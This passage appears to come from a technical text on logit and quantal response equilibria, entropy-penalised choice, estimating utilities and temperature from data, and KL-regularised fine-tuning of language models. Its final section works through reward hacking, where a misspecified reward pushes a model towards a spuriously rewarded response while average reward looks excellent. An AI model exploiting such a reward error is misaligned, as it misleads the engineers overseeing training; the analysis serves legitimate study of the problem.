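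In the logit equilibrium at β = 1, Row plays Up with probability 0.5 when the prize is 1, 0.722 when it is 4 and 0.894 when it is 9. Column plays Left less than half the time only if Right is strictly better, which requires Row to play Up more than half the time. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) proves for a similar game that a larger prize always makes Up more likely and Left less likely. The proof is not limited to the logit form, because it assumes only that choice probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs, that raising an option's payoff makes that option more likely, and that better options are more likely than worse ones.

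#### Changing the reference

Suppose Row's reference puts 0.2 on Up, while Column's stays uniform. Row's reference odds of Up fall from 1 to 0.25. If Column did not react, the probability of Up would drop from 0.722 to 0.394. But as Up becomes rarer, Column plays Left more often, which makes Up more attractive to Row. The solution at β = 1 is r = 0.517 and s = 0.491.

For a single decision maker, an error in the reference odds carries over in full to the predicted odds. In this game, Column's reaction cancels about a third of it. In other games, such as the traveller's dilemma, the reaction adds to the first effect. Two people each name a claim and the lower claimant gets a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey cite versions in which the Nash equilibrium is at the lowest claim while the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the highest.

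### Existence, and how many solutions there are

A logit equilibrium always exists in a finite game. Replacing every player's distribution at once with that player's Gibbs response to the others defines a map from combinations of distributions to combinations of distributions. This map is continuous, because Z is never zero and expected utilities are sums of payoffs weighted by products of probabilities. The set of all combinations is closed, bounded and convex (in the worked game it is the square of possible values of r and s). By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is an equilibrium.

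The worked game has only one solution at each β. In Row's equation r rises with s, while in Column's s falls as r rises, so the two curves cross once. Every zero-sum game also has a unique logit equilibrium, because relative entropy is strictly convex. For games in general, uniqueness is guaranteed only when β is small enough that a change in the players' probabilities produces a smaller change in their responses.

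More solutions can appear as β grows. Suppose two friends choose between cafés X and Y without talking. Each gets 2 if both go to X, 1 if both go to Y and 0 if they go to different cafés. If each goes to X with probability p, X's advantage is 3p − 1, so with uniform reference distributions the rule gives log(p/(1 − p)) = β(3p − 1). This equation has one solution when β is below 3.11. At β = 4 it has three, p = 0.9997, 0.235 and 0.024. As β grows further, these three solutions approach the game's Nash equilibria, p = 1, 1/3 and 0.

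Only the first of these connects smoothly to p = 0.5 at β = 0. McKelvey and Palfrey show that following this path selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. But the selection depends on the reference. In the café game, the path starts at the reference probability of X and cannot cross 1/3, where neither café has an advantage. The friends therefore end up at X if their reference probability of X is above 1/3, and at Y if it is below, even though both would prefer X.

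One way to compute a solution is to substitute each player's response into the other's equation repeatedly. This works in the Row and Column game at β = 1, but above about β = 1.5 the values oscillate without settling, even though the solution is still unique. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recommends starting at β = 0, where the answer is known, and following the path of solutions in small steps.

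### What McKelvey and Palfrey found

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to several earlier experiments by maximum likelihood, choosing the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. One was Ochs's 1995 experiment on the Row and Column game above. They converted payoffs to 1982 US cents. Ochs paid the two players at different rates, so a point was worth 0.2785 cents to Row and 1.1141 cents to Column. Applying the same λ to payoffs in cents therefore gives Column a β per point four times as large as Row's. At λ = 1.85, β is 0.52 for Row and 2.06 for Column.

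Bland and Turocy reproduced the estimates for each block of periods. The last two columns below give the relative entropy of the observed frequencies from the predicted ones, added over the two players, so lower is better:

| Periods | Observed Up, Left | λ | Logit Up, Left | Misfit, logit | Misfit, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 1.85 | 0.616, 0.383 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 1.57 | 0.610, 0.405 | 0.003 | 0.109 |
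| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 3.31 | 0.614, 0.301 | under 0.001 | 0.054 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | infinite | 0.500, 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The best-fitting logit equilibrium can never fit worse than Nash, because Nash is its limit as λ grows. But the improvement in the first three blocks is large for one extra parameter, and Row did favour Up, as the model predicts. The logit model overstates this preference in the first block, perhaps because players had not yet learned what to expect from each other. Nash fits that block worse than a prediction of half and half for both players, which has a misfit of 0.038.

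The infinite λ estimated for the last block is weak evidence that play had converged to the Nash equilibrium. Column still played Left 28.5% of the time, compared with 20% in the Nash equilibrium. The estimate reached its limit because Row played Up less than half the time. No logit equilibrium with uniform references allows this, and the Nash equilibrium was the closest one available.

Bland and Turocy also tried a common shortcut that holds the opponent's observed frequencies fixed and fits each player's choices as a separate decision problem. On the same four periods, it gives λ = 0, which means completely random play. Row played Up so rarely that Left was Column's better option, but Column mostly played Right. Under the shortcut, this looks like a failure to respond to payoffs, whereas the fixed-point method compares both players' frequencies with the equilibrium path.

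For the first block, Turocy calculated a log-likelihood of −2,796, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey reported −1,747. The ratio of these figures is almost exactly 2,048 to 1,280, so the mismatch would disappear if the block contained 1,280 plays rather than the 2,048 Turocy assumed. The estimated λ does not depend on the number of plays.

McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted zero-sum games from experiments by O'Neill, with four options per player, and by Rapoport and Boebel, with five. Their estimates of λ were about 1.3 and 0.25, or temperatures of 0.8 and 4 cents. A temperature estimated in one game is therefore a poor guide to the temperature in another, even when the payoffs are converted to the same currency.

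### Can quantal response fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a good fit in one game may not be evidence for the theory. In the general version of the theory, each option's payoff gets a random shock with mean zero. They proved that such shocks can reproduce any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every option has positive probability. This remains true if the shocks must be independent across options or identically distributed, but not if they must be both.

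Goeree, Holt and Palfrey give an example with one player and two options, worth 1 and 2. The better option has no shock, while the worse one has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The player then picks the worse option 90% of the time.

The logit form rules this out because its shocks are independent and identically distributed. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), proponents of the theory argue that this standard assumption is enough to make it testable. In the Row and Column game, the probability of Up must be above 0.5 and the probability of Left must be between 0.2 and 0.5, even if each player has a different β. Only 15% of the possible combinations of these probabilities meet both conditions, and a common β narrows them to a single curve.

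Haile and colleagues accept that the logit form has testable implications but note that the strength of those implications depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the logit form allows any rate of cooperation below one half. They recommend testing related games together while holding the distribution of shocks fixed, because estimating a new λ for each treatment makes the theory much harder to refute.

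The 2018 primer makes such a comparison using two experiments by Cooper and colleagues. With λ = 0.4, the logit equilibrium has 22% cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma, and the observed rate was 20–25%. In their battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the same λ gives the less selfish option a probability of 0.39. The observed frequency was 0.37, and the symmetric Nash equilibrium probability is 0.25. Agreement across two games is better evidence than a close fit in one, although the estimates from O'Neill's and Rapoport and Boebel's games show that a single λ does not always fit different games.

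The reply to Haile and colleagues also assumes a uniform reference. If a modeller can choose the reference q freely for each player and game, the logit form can again fit any data. For example, reference probabilities of 0.353 on Up and 0.267 on Left reproduce Ochs's last four periods exactly at β = 1 per point. A non-uniform reference is therefore testable only if the modeller fixes it in advance, perhaps from hurried choices, or keeps it the same across several games.

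### Moving in turn at different temperatures

When one player sees the other's choice before moving, we can work out the second player's response to each possible choice and then solve the first player's problem, without finding a fixed point. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends quantal response to sequential games by applying it at each decision point.

Ichikawa (2026), in *Thermal Min-Max Games*, gives the two players separate temperatures. A leader chooses x and a follower sees x and chooses y, after which the leader pays the follower V(x, y). Write q_L and q_F for their references and β_L and β_F for their inverse temperatures. The follower's probabilities are proportional to q_F(y) exp(β_F V(x, y)). The leader's are proportional to q_L(x) exp(−β_L φ(x)), where

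φ(x) = (1/β_F) log Σ q_F(y) exp(β_F V(x, y))

is the follower's penalised value after x. The leader's rule is convention (b), with φ as the cost.

In Ichikawa's main model, x and y are mixed strategies, so the follower sees the leader's probabilities but not the move that results. As first the follower's temperature and then the leader's falls to zero, the payment approaches the Nash value. This would not generally happen if the follower saw the actual move. In matching pennies, for example, a follower at zero temperature who sees the leader's coin always wins.

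Ichikawa also states that the model coincides exactly with the 1998 equilibrium when the sets of moves are finite, but this is not generally true if the follower's temperature is positive. The leader pays V, but φ is the expected payment minus the follower's penalty, which a leader who cares only about the payment should ignore. Suppose one move costs the leader 1.6 for certain, while another lets the follower choose between receiving 2 and 0. At β_F = 1 with a uniform reference, the follower takes the 2 with probability 0.881, so the expected payment is 1.762, while φ is 1.434. If β_L is also 1, the leader picks the second move with probability 0.541 using φ and 0.460 using the expected payment.

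The soft maximum would be the right value if the same person made both choices, as when someone picks a group of options and then one option within it, because that person would bear both penalties. It also causes no problem in simultaneous zero-sum games, because the opponent's penalty does not change with one's own move. In a sequential game, however, the follower's penalty depends on the leader's move, so including that penalty changes the leader's choice.

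Ichikawa uses the model to study large games with random payoffs. When the payoffs vary little, the average payment is proportional to 2β_F − β_L. Extra precision is then worth twice as much to the follower as to the leader, because the follower can adapt to what the leader has done. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and Ichikawa treats the results as conditional on steps that remain unproved for this model. The method's predictions for the leader's penalised value closely matched estimates from simulations at positive temperatures, with 80 options for the follower and 64 to 96 for the leader.

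## Recovering utilities, temperature and reference from observed choices

The estimates from games took the payoffs as known and searched only for β. Often an analyst knows less and starts with only the frequencies with which people choose each option. The algebra that confirmed the optimum already gave utility in terms of the choice probabilities:

u(x) = τ log( p(x)/q(x) ) + τ log Z.

The last term is the same for every option and cannot be recovered from choices, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the running example at τ = 1, log(p/q) is 0.973 for A, −0.027 for B and −1.027 for C. So A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, but the levels 2, 1 and 0 are a convention.

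### What a single set of choices leaves open

The inverted formula needs τ and q as inputs. Choices among three options supply only two independent numbers, the log-odds of A against C and of B against C. The unknowns are two utility differences, two reference log-odds and the temperature. All four people below choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179:

| Person | Utilities of A, B, C | Reference | τ |
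|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.084, 0.489, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.801, 0.163, 0.037 | 1 |

Person 2 has preferences twice as strong as person 1's but also twice the temperature. Person 3 has milder preferences and no habits. Person 4 likes C best but mostly picks A out of habit, so we cannot even tell from the frequencies alone which option someone prefers.

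The observed choice frequencies determine the sum log q(x) + βu(x) up to an additive constant. The ordinary logit rule assumes a uniform q, so an analyst who fits that rule attributes the whole sum to utility.

### Estimating β from counts

If the analyst knows the utilities and the reference, maximum likelihood gives β. Suppose people choose option x n(x) times out of N. The log-likelihood is

log L(β) = Σ n(x)( log q(x) + βu(x) ) − N log Z.

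The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is Σ n(x)u(x) − N·E_p[u], so the maximum-likelihood β makes the model's expected utility equal to the average utility of the options people chose. With 53 choices of A, 29 of B and 18 of C, that average is 1.35 and the estimate of β is 1. The second derivative is −N·Var_p(u), which gives a standard error of 1/√(N·Var_p(u)), or 0.13 here. At β = 5, a hundred choices would give a standard error of about 1, because people who nearly always pick the best option make few informative mistakes. If all hundred pick A, the likelihood keeps rising with β and there is no finite estimate.

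A question with a fairly clear answer can be more informative than a close call. With two options, a uniform reference and β near 1, a single choice is most informative about β when the utility gap is about 2.4, where people choose the better option 92% of the time. If the gap is much smaller, β hardly affects the choice, and if it is much larger, the choice is too predictable. Zhu and colleagues find a related pattern in their model of people reviewing an AI assistant's suggestions. The assistant learns most about how much a user dislikes large changes by suggesting something the user will probably reject.

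### Designs that separate the parts

To separate utility from the reference, an analyst has to vary one and hold the other fixed. One way is to multiply all the payoffs by a known factor s. The log-odds of A against C are then

log(q_A/q_C) + sβ(u_A − u_C),

a straight line in s whose intercept depends only on the reference. In the example the log-odds are 1.084 at s = 1 and 3.084 at s = 2. The slope is therefore 2 and the intercept −0.916, which gives the correct reference odds of 0.4.

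This design fails if β changes with the stakes. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* reports that the estimated inverse temperature rose with reward size when people chose between earlier and later rewards. If β rose from 1 to 1.5 as the stakes doubled, the log-odds at s = 2 would be 5.084, and the analyst would infer reference odds of 0.05. In the ball-counting experiments, β fell as the reward rose, which would make the inferred odds too high.

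Changing the time limit changes β and may leave u and q unchanged, but this variation alone doesn't identify q. Multiplying each reference weight by exp(cu), rescaling, and subtracting c from every β gives the same choice probabilities. For example, two time limits with β = 1 and 2 and a reference of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give the same probabilities as β = 0.5 and 1.5 with a reference of 0.353, 0.322 and 0.325. The analyst therefore needs a separate measurement of q, such as choices made so quickly that β is close to zero.

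In a third design, the analyst moves payoffs between labels. Breitmoser (2017), in *Discrete choice with presentation effects*, proves that two suitable tasks are enough to recover utilities and option weights, each up to its scale and an added constant. If the analyst exchanges the payoffs of A and C but keeps their names and positions the same, the log-odds of A against C go from 1.084 to −2.916. Their average, −0.916, is the reference part, and half their difference, 2, is the utility part. Moving a default from C to A works in the same way if the two options exchange reference weights. Reversing the order of a list may not work, because if people favour both the first and last items, the same two items keep their advantage after the reversal. Breitmoser therefore suggests arranging the options in a circle and rotating them.

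### Puzzles under time pressure

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) used time limits to test the Gibbs formula on 30 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles around a central pattern. Subjects had to set the colours of three central circles so that every patch matched at least one of them in colour and position. Only one of the eight possible answers was right. Subjects practised on 90 trials of 10 seconds each, then did 285 test trials of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds without knowing in advance how long each would last.

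Ortega and Stocker took q to be each subject's average choice across the test trials. They fitted a utility for every answer to every puzzle and a β for each duration, fixing the scale of β by hand. The fitted β rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the duration.

The average relative entropy between observed and fitted choices was 0.035 bits with q and 0.050 bits without it. Since the utilities could differ for every puzzle, either version could fit the choices at any single duration. The difference in fit therefore comes from how choices changed with time. With less time, people moved towards their usual answers rather than towards choosing all eight equally often. This supports a non-uniform reference, although the comparison somewhat favours one because q came from the same choices the model had to fit.

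The fitted utilities are harder to interpret. The test included a puzzle that nobody had practised, a colour-reversed version of the most common one. Its fitted utilities were fairly flat and varied between subjects, even though people presumably wanted to solve it as much as the other puzzles. In this task, u therefore reflects what people had learned as well as what they wanted.

### Round numbers in dictator games

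In a dictator game, one player decides how many tokens to give to another. Economists use the choices to estimate altruism, but people also like round numbers. In two experiments, each token was worth one point to the giver and two to the recipient. Splitting the points equally meant giving 20 tokens in the first experiment and 33 or 34 in the second, and equal splits were common only in the first.

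Breitmoser (2016), in *Stochastic choice, systematic mistakes and preference estimation*, argued that ignoring such effects biases utility estimates and makes preferences look unstable. In the 2017 paper, choice probabilities are proportional to exp(λu + κφ), where φ measures how round a number is. Multiples of 100 score 4, other multiples of 50 score 3, and so on down to 0 for ordinary whole numbers. In our notation, λ is β and κφ is log q up to a constant, so each step in roundness multiplies the reference weight by exp(κ). The scores come from research on how people round survey answers, so κ is the only parameter of q to estimate for each person.

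Breitmoser reanalysed four well-known experiments. On the altruism scale below, 0 means caring only about one's own payoff and 0.5 means giving both players equal weight:

| Experiment | How people chose | Average altruism, ordinary logit | Average altruism, with round-number weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | Gave a number | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Harrison and Johnson | Gave a number | 0.17 | 0.23 |
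| Cappelen and colleagues | Gave a number | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Fisman and colleagues | Used a graphical display | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With ordinary logit, people seem slightly spiteful in one experiment and completely impartial (0.50) in another. Using the round-number weights narrows the range of estimates from 0.57 to 0.21. The bias can go in either direction, depending on which choices are round. The 0.50 estimate may also be partly due to limited data, since that experiment recorded only two choices per person and never varied a token's value to the recipient.

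Breitmoser then predicted number-entry experiments from parameters estimated in the others. On a scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 1 is a perfect match to the observed frequencies, the weighted model scored 0.76 to 0.82 and ordinary logit 0.18 to 0.39. In the graphical experiment, where people saw no token numbers, the weights barely improved the fit. This suggests that the weighted model's advantage elsewhere doesn't come merely from its flexibility, which would probably have improved the fit there too.

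### Random shocks give the same probabilities

Even a perfect fit would not show that anyone chooses under a relative-entropy penalty, because random utility can produce the same choice probabilities. Daniel McFadden based a theory of the logit rule on random utility in 1974. In this theory, a random shock ε is added to the utility of each option. The shocks are independent across options and follow the extreme-value distribution, P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t/τ)).

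To derive the formula, define T(x) = exp(−(u(x) + ε(x))/τ) for each option. The chosen option, which has the highest total u + ε, has the smallest T. From the distribution of the shock,

P(T(x) > t) = exp(−t·exp(βu(x))),

so T(x) behaves like the time until an alarm goes off, when the alarm for x goes off at a rate of exp(βu(x)). The probability that one alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the logit rule.

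Adding τ log q(x) to each utility changes the rate to q(x) exp(βu(x)) and gives the full Gibbs formula. The temperature now measures noise, since the standard deviation of each shock is about 1.28τ. Under this account, person 1 in the earlier table chooses the best option every time without effortful deliberation, but their tastes vary from one occasion to the next around an average that includes the term τ log q(x).

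McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, also points out that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit without any theory of choice behind it. The lack of a theory does no harm if the analyst only wants to predict choices from the same menu, but it matters for measuring welfare or predicting what happens if people get more time.

Replacing the logit with another formula does not solve the problem. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under mild conditions on the shocks, every random-utility model gives the same choice probabilities as some model of costly attention, and vice versa. The shocks may be correlated between options, as in the nested logit and many probit models. Each distribution of shocks has its own cost function, called a generalised entropy, which is ordinary entropy when the shocks are independent and extreme-value.

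With two options, random shocks to utility and a cost on choice probabilities can produce the same choice probabilities. Suppose the first option's utility is higher by Δ and random shocks make people choose it with probability F(Δ). Someone who instead picks the probability p of choosing it to maximise pΔ − c(p) sets c′(p) = Δ. If c′ is the inverse of F, this gives p = F(Δ). For the logit, the inverse is log(p/(1 − p)), which is the derivative of p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Normal shocks imply a different cost.

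For more options, Fosgerau and colleagues start from the expected highest total, W(u), as a function of the utilities u. The derivatives of W are the choice probabilities. The corresponding cost of a distribution p is the largest value of Σ p(x)u(x) − W(u) over all u. For the logit at τ = 1, W is log Σ exp(u(x)), and the cost is Σ p(x) log p(x).

The equivalence holds for one menu and one prior belief at a time. When people learn before they choose, changing the menu or the prior can change q, and the shifts in the matching random-utility model must then change too. This is why the attention experiment with an added option could provide evidence against random utility. For a fixed menu, evidence of a penalty has to come from data other than the choices, such as how long people take or what they would pay for an easier task.

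### Fine-tuning a language model

Engineers who fine-tune language models set up and solve the same problem themselves, so they know q and choose τ. The options are possible responses to a prompt, the utility is a reward for each response, and the reference is the starting model. The optimum is again q exp(βu)/Z. Papers in this field usually write β for the temperature, so their β is τ here. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered a result control theorists already knew.

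The relative entropy is easy to estimate by adding up the differences in log-probability between the two models over the tokens, or word fragments, of each sampled response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. But a program cannot compute Z exactly, because Z is a sum over every possible response, and with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

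Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids Z by using the inverted formula. It assumes that people comparing two responses follow a logit rule with a temperature of 1, so they prefer w to l with probability σ(u(w) − u(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Substituting the inverted formula gives

u(w) − u(l) = τ log( p(w)/q(w) ) − τ log( p(l)/q(l) ).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so τ log Z cancels. Training then adjusts p directly to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. In the running example, people would prefer A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and at τ = 1 the fit is best when log(p/q) differs by 2 between A and C. The assumption about the raters also fixes the scale of utility, which can't be determined from choices alone.

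With unlimited data from raters who follow the assumed rule, direct preference optimisation leads to the same difference in log(p/q) between two responses as the original objective, and so to the same odds. This holds even when the reference strongly favours the worse response, in which case the optimum can favour it too, as in the earlier example with reference odds of 999 to 1. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims, to the contrary, that the two objectives diverge in this case.

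The two methods differ when data are limited. If every recorded rater prefers A to C, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio difference grows, so training pushes the odds of C against A towards zero whatever the reference distribution. The same problem arises when estimating β from people who always choose A. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the implied rewards tended towards infinity.

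#### How closely trained models follow the formula

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical training algorithms optimise only an approximation to the objective. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared two algorithms on summarising posts and answering users, and found that as the penalty varied, both achieved very similar rewards for a given relative entropy. This suggests the choice between them matters little, but both could fall short of the optimum by the same amount.

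Some evidence suggests a large gap between trained models and the Gibbs distribution. When answers are simply right or wrong, the Gibbs formula raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so it cannot lower the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts. But Dymetman cites studies in which trained models were more accurate than the starting model on a single attempt, yet sometimes less likely to get a right answer in many attempts. Those models cannot have been close to the Gibbs distribution for that reward. In some cases that distribution may not have been the optimum of the training objective, because recent large training runs have left out the penalty.

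*ARMOR* (2026) measured relative entropy in both directions during training. Raising the penalty sharply reduced KL(p‖q), but KL(q‖p) fell much more slowly. Under the exact formula, the two become nearly equal as the penalty grows. In the running example, raising τ from 0.5 to 2 lowers KL(p‖q) from 0.915 to 0.084 and KL(q‖p) from 1.213 to 0.081. A persistent gap therefore suggests that the trained models gave almost no probability to some responses that would keep more under the formula.

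Sampling can come closer to the Gibbs formula than training. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the starting model's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of four has an average reward of 0.8 and a relative entropy of 0.636, while the Gibbs distribution with the same average reward has a relative entropy of 0.617. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) picks n at random from a Poisson distribution and calculates that the excess relative entropy is then at most 0.007 for uniform rewards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, ordinary best-of-n also approaches the Gibbs distribution as responses get longer, but n must grow exponentially with their length.

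#### When the reward is wrong

A model can match the formula exactly and still behave badly if the reward is wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part. Because the formula exponentiates their sum, the spurious part multiplies each weight by a separate factor.

Suppose the running example has a fourth response, D, with a reference probability of 0.001 and a true utility of 0. The reward model mistakenly gives D a reward of 6 but is right about A, B and C:

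| τ | Probability of D | Average reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.001 | 0.705 | 0.699 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 1.093 | 1.015 |
| 1 | 0.126 | 1.937 | 1.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.923 | 5.673 | 0.136 |

Lowering the temperature helps at first, because the reward scores most responses correctly. Below τ = 1, lowering it further does more harm than good because of the error in the reward. At τ = 0.5 the result is worse than the starting model, but an engineer who tracks only the average reward would not notice, because it looks excellent.

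*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes the penalty as a last resort, which limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not correct it. This may help explain why some training runs do well without a penalty. One such run it cites used rule-based rewards, which leave less room for such error than a learned model of human preferences.

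The penalty may not limit the damage if the reward has a heavy tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes how the average reward can then grow without bound while relative entropy stays small, as happened with the lognormal reference. If the extreme rewards are errors, true quality may not improve. The paper replaces relative entropy with a Rényi divergence, which makes the optimal weights grow as a power of the reward rather than exponentially. It proves that, for a wide class of reward distributions, a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the average reward finite.
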